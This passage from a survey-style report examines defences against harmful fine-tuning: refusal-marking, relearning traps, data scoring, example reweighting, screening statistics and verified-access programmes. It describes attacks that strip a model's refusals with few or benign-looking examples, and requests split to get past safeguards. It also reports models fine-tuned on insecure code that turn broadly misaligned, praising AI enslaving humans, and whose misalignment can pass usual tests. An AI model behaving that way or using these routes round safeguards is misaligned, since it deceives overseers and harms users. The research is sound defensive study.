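Ronchetti trained the Qwen model for 100 steps on other hazardous passages, and its hazardous knowledge did not recover. This is weak evidence that the method resists fine-tuning, because the method had lowered that knowledge by only about a point, leaving little to recover. Prompting was a bigger problem. In a separate test, compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% when Ronchetti asked directly to 15.8% when a single harmless question and answer came first.

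### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it is supposed to withhold. In their method, Token Inoculation, the model keeps its hazardous knowledge and learns to give hazardous answers only after a special marker.

They took 5,000 of the WMDP biology papers and scored each sentence for hazard. Two lists of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and one about clinical medicine, define the scale. If $m$ and $c$ are the average numerical representations of sentences that match each list, and $e(x)$ is the representation of sentence $x$, the score is

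$$s(x) = \cos\big(e(x),\, m - c\big).$$

They put the marker before every sentence that scored above 0.15 (40.5% of sentences) and continued pretraining the model on the result. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker before the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker. The provider never inserts the marker when the model is in use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

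Token Inoculation reduced Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as wrong. Accuracy on a mixture of benign biology, virology and non-science questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training, which used the same data without the hazardous answers, reduced hazardous accuracy to 1.9% but also reduced benign accuracy to 47.9%. In virology, which O'Brien and colleagues left out of their benign test, the model refused 97 of 166 benign questions after ordinary refusal training and 33 after Token Inoculation. When the questions had no answer options, the model trained with Token Inoculation still refused 30% of them.

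Lee and colleagues tested their explanation by varying the share of marked answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective in what they refused, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. Knowledge therefore helps, but it leaves much of the variation in selectivity unexplained.

The boundary depends on the keyword lists and the threshold, both of which Lee and colleagues chose. They looked for the threshold that best balanced the benchmark scores, which was 0.15 for multiple-choice questions and 0.05 for open questions. The 0.05 threshold marks about 64.5% of the sentences. The same sentence can therefore count as hazardous or not depending on the test format. One sentence marked at 0.15 is ordinary immunology, explaining which immune cells control Epstein–Barr virus infection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the keyword method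 is approximate and that changing the boundary for a different deployment would mean marking and training again.

Token Inoculation also assumes that outsiders see only the model's output. Somebody who downloads the weights could insert the marker or fine-tune the refusals away, and the hazardous knowledge would still be there. Lee and colleagues say that an open-weight release would need other defences. The assumption also excludes customers of a fine-tuning service, so Token Inoculation makes refusals more selective but is not yet a safeguard against harmful fine-tuning.

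### Can a model relearn what it lost?

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing selected knowledge can't stop harmful fine-tuning. Unlearning leaves a model's command of language, reasoning and ability to learn from new data largely intact. An attacker can use all of these when fine-tuning the model, so the model doesn't need the knowledge that the defender removed.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, protected either by representation noising or by NPO, a method related to SimNPO. They fine-tuned the models on 500 harmful examples and tested them on 500 new harmful prompts. The protected models were at first less harmful than an unprotected one, but this advantage disappeared after about 400 fine-tuning steps.

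If the argument is right, defenders face an unpleasant choice. With a narrow definition of harm, they remove something that the model can soon relearn. To prevent relearning they would need a definition so broad that it took in general ability, which is what benign users want the model for. Yi and colleagues propose to destroy general ability only when somebody attacks. Their safeguard minimises

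$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\ell(\theta; D_H);\, D_{\text{general}}\big).$$

The first term is ordinary safety training. The second simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and rewards the model if that step pushes it towards repeating a single fixed word, whatever the prompt. Benign fine-tuning should not trigger this trap. But the defender needs $D_H$ to define which direction is harmful, and Yi and colleagues used 5,000 examples from an expanded version of BeaverTails. An attacker who trains on virology papers might never trigger the trap, because research papers don't resemble harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

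The filtering experiment suggests that general ability isn't enough for fast relearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers, and the models resisted the attack even though they had nearly the same general ability as the unfiltered model. They also protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, but that protection failed much sooner. A likelier explanation for fast relearning is that unlearning leaves much of the old knowledge in place, and fine-tuning uncovers it.

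Yi and colleagues measured compliance, though, while O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge. A model can't work out which mutation appeared in a particular experiment from general intelligence alone, but it can learn to comply with requests from a few examples. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They examined a smaller model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found it only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than an unfiltered one. The argument from general ability therefore holds up fairly well when harm means compliance.

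It also partly applies to knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it, and no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. An attacker who has the right documents can therefore rely on the model's general ability to use them. O'Brien and colleagues reply that somebody who can find the documents may not need the model much. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not a large attack in absolute terms, and expect collecting good training data to be a greater obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models were also weak for their size, so a more capable model might relearn faster.

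A broad definition of harm is more likely to hinder people whose legitimate work is close to what it covers than to reduce a model's general knowledge. A filter that discarded a twelfth of the pretraining documents barely affected the model's MMLU score. But the hazardous papers in the fine-tuning attack were published research, much of it on viruses. A vaccine laboratory that wanted to adapt a filtered model to its own field would train it on similar papers, and would presumably make as little progress as the attacker.

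## Harmless-looking training data with harmful effects

A filter would probably flag the vaccine laboratory's papers because of their content. Most of the safeguards described so far also define harm by content, since they collect harmful examples in $D_H$ and look for similar ones. A fine-tuning service can also judge a job by how the training changes the model, and the two approaches often give different results.

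### Two definitions of a harmful job

Under a definition by content, a person or a classifier reads the uploaded dataset $D$, and the job counts as harmful if too many of the examples are. Under a definition by effect, the provider compares the model before and after training. If $M$ is the original model, $M_D$ the model after training on $D$, and $f$ a measure of harmfulness, the job is harmful when

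$$f(M_D) - f(M) > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest increase the provider will accept.

A provider can apply the first definition before training, using only the data. The second requires a trained model, or a good prediction of how the model will behave after training. Its result also depends on the original model, the training settings and the choice of $f$, so the same upload can be harmful for one model and harmless for another.

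Safety training data look harmful but have a good effect. They pair harmful requests with refusals, so a filter that reads only the requests would reject them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, after which 91.8% of its answers to harmful requests got the worst possible rating. When they added 100 safety examples to the training data, the figure fell to 23.0%.

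### Ordinary instruction data weakens refusals

The same study also found that harmless data can have a harmful effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public sets of general instructions with answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

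| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These increases are much smaller than those from openly harmful data, where ten examples took GPT-3.5 Turbo to 88.8%. But they came from a single pass through data that many people use with no bad intent. Part of the harm came from the training settings, since higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama-2 more harmful when it was trained on Alpaca.

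The paper also tested how well 2023 filters recognised openly harmful data. Three general moderation tools flagged between 17% and 27% of 100 harmful answers, and OpenAI's own screening of the upload flagged none of the examples. GPT-4 gave all 100 answers the worst rating, so a better classifier could have caught this data, but it wouldn't help with Alpaca, because Alpaca's examples contain little or nothing objectionable.

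### Predicting the effect of each example

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, try to predict which benign examples will weaken a model's refusals. They first examined how benign fine-tuning changes the activations of Llama-3-8B. The fine-tuned model still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, but its activations on harmful requests had moved towards those typical of compliance. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning made the model more compliant in general without removing its ability to detect harmful requests.

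Their method, DataShield, scores each training example by how far it would push the model in that direction:

1. The defender takes 100 harmful requests, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. The average activation on the compliant answers minus the average on the refusals gives the compliance direction $v$.
2. The defender picks the layer of the model at which the two kinds of answer are easiest to tell apart.
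3. For a training example with request $x$ and answer $y'$, the defender computes

$$s(x) = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v,$$

   where $h$ is the average activation over an answer and $y$ is the answer the model would have given by itself. To save computing time, the method approximates $h(y)$ by the activation at the end of the request.
4. The defender ranks the examples and drops those with the highest scores.

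To test the ranking, the researchers trained models on only the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. They did the same with scores from Llama Guard, a content filter that estimates the probability that an example is unsafe. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers after fine-tuning to the requests in DirectHarm4, a public test set. The rate before fine-tuning was 12.75%.

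| The 1,000 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.75% | 37.00% |
| Highest DataShield scores | 63.75% | 91.00% |
| Lowest DataShield scores | 1.50% | 2.00% |
| Least safe according to Llama Guard | 43.75% | 82.50% |
| Safest according to Llama Guard | 18.75% | 66.75% |

Llama Guard's ranking had some value, since the examples it rated least safe did more damage than random ones. But on Dolly, so did the examples it rated safest. The researchers relied on Llama Guard to judge whether the trained models' answers were harmful, but it did not reliably identify which training examples would lead to harmful answers.

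A real service would want to keep most of a customer's data. In a more realistic test, the researchers took 10,000 examples from each dataset and dropped the 20% with the highest scores. The harmful rates on DirectHarm4 were:

| Model | Before training | Alpaca, all | Alpaca, filtered | Dolly, all | Dolly, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
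| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

DataShield did better than the four rival methods in this comparison, but a model trained on filtered Dolly data still answered about half of the harmful requests. The risk seems to be spread over much of the dataset rather than concentrated in a few bad examples. The table also shows that the effect depends partly on the model, because the same Alpaca examples hurt Llama-3-8B far less than the other two models.

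The highest-scoring examples tended to be long answers to open questions, such as a reflective paragraph about being a parent and a list of quick ways to lose all one's money. The lowest-scoring examples were mostly classification tasks, questions about a given passage, and simple factual questions such as whether cats have wings. A customer who wants a classifier would lose little to this filter, but one who wants an assistant that gives advice could lose many of the most useful examples. The experiments measured only safety, so they don't show how much worse the filtered data would be for the customer's task.

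### Insecure code

Ordinary instruction data make a model more compliant with harmful requests. Another kind of data can make a model behave badly even when the request is harmless. Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first reported this effect in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

"Emergent Misalignment" reports an experiment in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new programming requests. When asked about things unrelated to code, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or advised illegal acts. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared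 with none from the original GPT-4o.

In one control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Neither this training nor training on secure code led to similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the training data matters, not only its content. Giving flawed code to someone who asked for help looks like sabotage, but not if a teacher requested it for a class.

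A filter that checks only the code can't distinguish the two datasets, so it has to accept or reject both, and rejecting both blocks the teacher. A filter that also checks the requests could separate them, but its designers would have to know in advance that pairing the code with an ordinary request for help makes the data more harmful. Most people would guess the reverse, because the teaching version contains explicit requests for security flaws.

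Another of their datasets shows that harmful training data may contain little for a filter to read. It consists of 14,927 continuations of number sequences, generated by a language model under an instruction to be evil and misaligned. The researchers then removed the instruction, leaving only lists of numbers, in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appear often. GPT-4o also became misaligned after training on these lists, and the effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

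The experiment also raises a problem for the definition by effect. The models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but mostly continued to refuse openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned. A provider that measured $f$ only by sending harmful requests could therefore pass the insecure-code model. A definition by effect still needs a list of effects to test for, and it can miss any effect that is not on the list.

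### How well the finding has held up

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found the same effect. Misaligned behaviour rose on all six tests, including by 13.4 percentage points on general alignment and 23.1 on deception. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of these, they also trained models on the same requests with good answers, and those models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the answers have to be bad in some way.

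The size of the effect is much less certain. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the 20% rate in the original experiment comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that superficial features of the data can change the results. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in which kinds had increased.

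The teaching control is the most important result for anyone writing a definition, but it has turned out to be weaker than it first looked. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the two versions of the code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the ordinary version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. At the first training step, the ordinary version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, so the implied intent had some influence, but too little to show in the answers. The experiment used one fairly small model, in which the whole effect was weak. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the separate concern that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its training data. The paper treats the teaching version as an example, and its test puts each question in a classroom-style framing like the one used in training.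 The hidden misalignment disappeared when the model being trained had written the training answers itself.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. One theory is that a model learns something like a set of characters from the text it reads, and that training it on bad answers in one subject strengthens a bad character that then appears everywhere. Nadaf's evidence supports this. He recorded how the model's activations differed when the same answers followed a description of the speaker as reckless rather than careful. Removing those differences throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and argues for studying how similarly the model treats the training data and other text.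 Other researchers look for the cause in the training process.

If a small set of internal directions accounts for most of the effect, a fine-tuning provider could monitor or block them during any job, whatever the training data. However, blocking them in Nadaf's experiment also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so a customer with a legitimate use for such data would not get a model that had learned it. A provider might also be able to predict the effect before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. That could help a provider choose test questions, but the provider would also have to predict which uploads are dangerous.

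### Screening, testing and weighting

A provider can combine the two definitions, as Microsoft does when it screens the uploaded data and then tests the trained model. The screening looks for content such as violence and hate, which doesn't include insecure code or lists of numbers, so only the test of the trained model might catch them.

A provider that tests the finished model has to pay for the training first, and a customer whose model fails may not know which examples to remove. The result also depends on the test questions, as it did for the insecure-code models.

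A provider can also act during training, by giving suspicious examples less influence. *Antibody*, a method from March 2026, does this in two stages. Before any customer arrives, the provider trains the model so that its loss on known harmful examples is nearly flat, much like BECON's plateau. Then, while training on a customer's data, it gives each example $(x, y)$ a score

$$r(x,y) = \ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)},$$

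where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model currently gives to the customer's answer and $\pi(y_r\mid x)$ the probability it gives to a standard refusal. The weight of an example within its batch is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ.

Suppose a batch has three benign examples with a score of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −2, and $\tau$ is 1. In ordinary training, each example would have a quarter of the influence. With this method, each benign example gets 33.1% and the harmful one gets 0.6%. The provider recalculates the weights for every batch, so the method needs no labels for the customer's data.

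The experiments used uploads in which 20% of the examples were harmful. The table compares Antibody with ordinary training on Llama-2-7B. The harmful score is the same measure used in the BECON tests, and accuracy is measured on the customer's task.

| Customer's task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, Antibody | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 36.29% | 1.48% | 92.70% | 93.55% |
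| AGNEWS (news) | 34.57% | 1.24% | 85.40% | 87.30% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 23.94% | 1.24% | 10.90% | 15.07% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 39.48% | 24.18% | 61.43% | 58.10% |

On arithmetic, the flat loss alone lowered the harmful score to 13.02%, and weighting lowered it further to 4.44%. The rest of the reduction came from training the model in advance to keep refusing after a simulated attack. When the arithmetic upload was clean, Antibody's harmful score was 0.95%, compared with 2.05% after ordinary training, and its accuracy was 3.6 points higher. Control over the training helps a defender. With a quarter of the upload harmful, Antibody scored 1.29%, while BECON, which acts only before the customer's training, scored 7.06% on the same task.

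AlpacaEval is the exception. Its open-ended requests are the kind of data that did the most damage in the DataShield experiments and that looks most like harmful questions and answers. This suggests that the weighting works best when the customer's task is easy to tell apart from harm. But the AlpacaEval runs also lasted 100 passes through the data instead of 20, which may explain some of the difference.

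In effect, Antibody defines a harmful example as one that the safety-trained model is more likely to refuse than to answer. If that model refuses too many legitimate questions about medicines, a pharmacy's examples will get little weight. The weighting would probably not stop training on insecure code, because the model is unlikely to refuse an ordinary programming request. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an otherwise benign example can contain harmful supervision, so scoring whole examples can also be too coarse.

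### Most flagged jobs may be harmless

Even an accurate screen can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, if harmful jobs are rare. Suppose that 1 job in 1,000 is harmful, and that a screen catches 95% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented, but the screen would be a good one. Out of 100,000 jobs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
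| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged jobs, or about 9%, are harmful. For half of the flagged jobs to be harmful, the screen would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless jobs while still catching 95% of the harmful ones.

A provider that screens examples individually has to accept uploads with some flagged examples. If its classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples, a harmless upload of 1,000 examples will contain about ten flagged ones, so rejecting every upload with a flagged example would mean rejecting almost every upload of that size. This tolerance is risky because fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo stop refusing harmful requests.

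A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the provider trains the 1,094 flagged models and tests them, and the test has the same error rates as the screen. If the errors are independent, about 90 harmful jobs and 10 harmless ones fail both checks, so 90% of the rejected jobs are harmful. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a job with many borderline examples may cause errors in both the screen and the test. This arrangement also never tests the jobs that passed the screen, which probably include Alpaca, the lists of numbers and the insecure code. The provider has to test every model to catch those.

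The base rate of harmful jobs depends on how "harmful" is defined. One in 1,000 might be plausible if it means that the customer uploaded harmful material. If it means that training made the model noticeably less safe, the results for Alpaca and Dolly suggest that harmful jobs could be common. More flags would then be correct, but most flagged customers would have done nothing wrong.

The provider's response to a flag should therefore depend on how often flags are wrong. Closing an account because of a flag would be indefensible when only 9% of flags are correct. A person could review the 1,094 flagged jobs, or the provider could ask those customers to prove their identity, though these checks would take time and reduce privacy. Adding safety data to the upload or reducing the weight of a few examples burdens an innocent customer much less, and a provider can do either to every job without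 deciding who is an attacker.

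## Who draws the line, and what they can know about the user

Someone has to decide what counts as harmful before anyone can build a filter or a harmful dataset $D_H$, though a provider can wait to decide which customers are attackers. Safeguard researchers mostly leave the definition of harm to the developer.

### The developer's choice

Henderson and colleagues compare the developer's job to red teaming, a security exercise in which a team plays the adversary to find weaknesses. They accept that choosing which tasks to block involves value judgements that can encode biases, and they recommend considering a range of perspectives.

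The practical case for this is strong, because the choice has to be made before release, when only the developer can change the weights. But red teaming isn't enough to make that choice, because red teams are good at thinking of ways to do harm, and a decision to block a task also depends on who would lose if it were blocked. A red team asked about gender identification would probably think of a state using it to persecute people long before it thought of someone checking a hiring tool for bias.

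According to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, this kind of research requires consensus on what counts as harm. A developer can build a safeguard alone, but researchers can compare safeguards only if they agree on what should be blocked. The paper also warns that a definition may favour some groups over others. If a developer fills the dataset $D_H$ with insults aimed at minorities in its own country, fine-tuning the model to abuse a minority elsewhere might remain easy. If the dataset also includes slurs that members of a group use among themselves, the safeguard may stop that group from adapting the model to its own speech.

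### Law, experts and the public

Legislators could draw the line instead. Their rules apply to every developer, and people can challenge them in court. Henderson and colleagues cite Flynn, a researcher who recommended that the United States consider export controls on AI hardware, which it imposed in 2022. The US had already controlled some software. A 2020 rule covers programs for analysing satellite and similar images if they meet four criteria:

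- They have a graphical interface for identifying objects in the images.
- They even out differences of scale, colour and rotation in the example images.
- They train a particular type of neural network to detect the object.
- They use that network to find the object by matching its rotational pattern.

An official can check these criteria, but they don't cover general-purpose models. In a demonstration that Henderson and colleagues cite, somebody used only open-source software to adapt CLIP, a general model that relates images to text, to analyse satellite images. Yet Flynn opposed extending export controls to general-purpose models, arguing that people would evade them as they evade controls on pirated software, and that the restrictions would harm innovation. A law, like the definition of a harmful dataset, can be too narrow or too broad. Controls on a whole model are broad because, while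 they last, they affect a foreign hospital as much as a foreign weapons programme. Turner, in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science*, reports that Anthropic was preparing to restore global access to its Fable 5 model after the US lifted export controls.

Experts know more than legislators about what is dangerous. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that companies define categories of sensitive knowledge with specialists in each field. Biologists could start from biosafety levels, the scale of precautions for handling dangerous organisms. Such frameworks mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to break them down further. For a dangerous pathogen, they might separately consider how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and use the specialised equipment. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence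 that this can work, because it lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

The experts would rate each piece of knowledge by how often it enables harmless and harmful uses, but frequency alone is a poor guide when a single misuse could kill thousands of people. Wybitul himself raises the strongest objection, that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work needs. In that case, expertise doesn't settle where the line should be. A virologist can estimate how much a restriction would slow vaccine research, but deciding whether the added safety is worth the delay requires a value judgment.

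The call for a range of perspectives could also mean asking the public. If a definition can favour some groups over others, the people who stand to lose have a claim to be heard. However, a majority may be willing to sacrifice a minority's interests, and may even support persecution by a state, the harm that worries Henderson and colleagues most. A public debate over the exact contents of a $D_H$ about weapons would also spread the dangerous material in it. Public input is better suited to questions of principle, such as how much inconvenience researchers should accept, than to labelling examples.

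### From a licence to a dataset

Written lists of forbidden uses already exist. Responsible-AI licences such as OpenRAIL let people download a model on condition that they don't use it for certain purposes. Henderson and colleagues report that these licences restrict defamation, disinformation, medical advice and use by law enforcement. Companies that host models also have lists. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives approved security professionals wider access to the company's models but still bans some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference.

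Henderson and colleagues describe the entries in standard licences as "restricted tasks" and say that task blocking builds such restrictions into the training objective. But most of the entries depend on something that a training example doesn't contain:

| Forbidden use | List | What a training example may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | OpenRAIL | Whether a patient will rely on the answer |
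| Defamation | OpenRAIL | Whether the accusation is true |
| Law enforcement use | OpenRAIL | Who the user is |
| Denial-of-service attack | Anthropic | Whether the system's owner agreed to a test |
| Extortion | Anthropic | Whether anyone will send the threat |

Medical advice is the easiest of these to turn into data. A defender could collect a few thousand patient questions with answers. For example, a patient might ask whether someone on the blood thinner warfarin can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the answer would warn of bleeding. The inputs and outputs are clear, and a safeguard could probably make this kind of answer harder to learn. But the same question and answer could appear in a pharmacy exam, a leaflet or a tool whose answers a doctor checks. The clause is presumably meant to protect patients from bad advice that nobody has checked, whereas the dataset represents medical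 question answering in general. Adding the exam questions to the benign dataset $D_B$ wouldn't help, because the safeguard would then have to block and preserve the same examples.

Defamation is harder. A statement is defamatory, roughly, if it is false and damages somebody's reputation. Suppose $D_H$ contains 1,000 requests for news reports that accuse a named person of taking bribes, each with a finished report. If the person did take bribes, the report may be good journalism, and the text doesn't show whether they did. The defender could use only statements that courts have found defamatory, but the dataset would be small, mix the laws of different countries and repeat the defamation. Inventing the people would avoid repeating it, but accusations against invented people are neither true nor false of anyone, so the model would learn to resist writing accusations in general, which would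 hinder a newspaper that wanted to fine-tune it on crime reporting.

An attacker might not even notice the safeguard, because all the training data can be benign. Somebody who wants to publish lies about a politician can fine-tune the model on truthful news reports to get the style right, then put the lie in the prompt.

There is no distinctive data to collect for the clause on law enforcement, because a police force that adapts a model to transcribe interviews could use the same recordings and transcripts as a radio station.

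A licence can still cover all of these cases, since a court can look at who used the model, what they published and whether it was true. But licences are hard to enforce. Henderson and colleagues point out that violators may live in countries that don't enforce the licence, that they are hard to identify, and that a developer may be unable to afford monitoring and lawsuits. People willing to commit fraud are also unlikely to be deterred by a licence.

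### Access that depends on who is asking

Wybitul's proposal starts from the question "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. He argues that the harmfulness of such grey-zone requests depends on who makes them and why, so no analysis of the text alone can get both cases right. A model can try to infer the user's purpose from the conversation, but the user can lie.

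Attackers can also exploit the grey zone by splitting a request. A model may refuse to explain how to modify a virus to avoid immune detection, but answer a series of ordinary questions whose answers together give the same information. To stop this without refusing the vaccine researcher, a provider needs information that is harder to fake, such as a verified identity, an affiliation or an official certificate.

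Under the scheme, the system checks each output against the experts' categories as the model writes it. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge remains open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and names the one they need. When the classification is uncertain, the system can answer but keep a fuller record for review. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user.

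For requests that a model would refuse anyway, he argues that verification can only help legitimate users, who can now get an answer by proving who they are. Allowing this is safe only if the checks stop most attackers. The drawback is clearer for requests that models now answer freely, because legitimate users would have to verify their identity to keep access they already have.

To estimate that burden, Wybitul considers a deliberately crude rule that requires verification for every query about pathogens. He used a dataset of a million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, sorted by topic. He counted topics that contained fragments such as "virus", "bacteria", "genom" or "infect", excluded some false matches, and found that the rule would affect 0.85% of queries. A similar count for all of biology gave 2.98%. For comparison, he cites an existing safety filter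 that mistakenly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

Wybitul calls this an upper bound on friction, but it may not be one. The keyword "neuro" would catch a lot of brain research, but the list would miss a topic described only as vaccine development. More importantly, a rule that interrupts 0.85% of all queries could still interrupt nearly every query from a virologist. The data also exclude business customers, which probably include many professional laboratories.

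Verification also links people's real identities to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and forms of monitoring that protect privacy. Some researchers will lack the right certificate because their country doesn't issue one. He suggests that companies approve these researchers individually until the companies can arrange something better with local authorities.

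### Verified access in 2026

Versions of this idea are now in use, mainly for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is called Daybreak. OpenAI describes the requirements for individuals, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes a government ID. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for organisations. The main requirements are:

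| Programme | Who can apply | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity, a description of their security work, and secure sign-in for organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Background checks, controlled devices, and evidence such as certificates or past test reports |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test systems such as power grids, and a review in collaboration with the US government |
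| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | Adults in supported regions | A paid plan, a government ID and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission |

These programmes use the same kind of information as the licence clauses. OpenAI defines approved biology research by its purpose, such as vaccine development, public health work or supervised teaching. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams applying for Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. The code doesn't show this approval, which distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in.

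The programmes also show that, in practice, the companies draw the line, sometimes together with the US government, and can change it quickly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that users may now search for software vulnerabilities with the model, but still may not develop ways to exploit them. The change contributed to a 60% drop in false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards, so many of those errors may have come from the definition rather than the classifier that applied it.

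These access rules burden some users more than others. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single proof of standing, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of the accepted proofs must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, among other conditions. Independent researchers can't qualify. If someone fails Daybreak's identity verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or give details of the checks, which makes mistakes hard to contest. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" under the standard safeguards and offers special access to select institutions. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company's Fable models will continue to block professional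 biology and drug development queries, although Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists.

Users can also lose some privacy. Anthropic generally keeps the data of everyone in its cybersecurity programme to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

Verifying a user's identity also doesn't establish what their work is for. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse included five cases of biological research that could help weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes one in which a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. According to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further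 biological weapon research*, Anthropic called the people involved "working scientists" and said that it did not assert that they intended harm. A credential could have confirmed that they were scientists, but not what their research was for.

These cases show that a provider with full access to the conversations can remain unsure of a user's aims. They don't test verified access, because the scientists had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, so they might have failed a proper application. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* says that the company's own checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work in combination with other safeguards.

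### Which harms each approach can address

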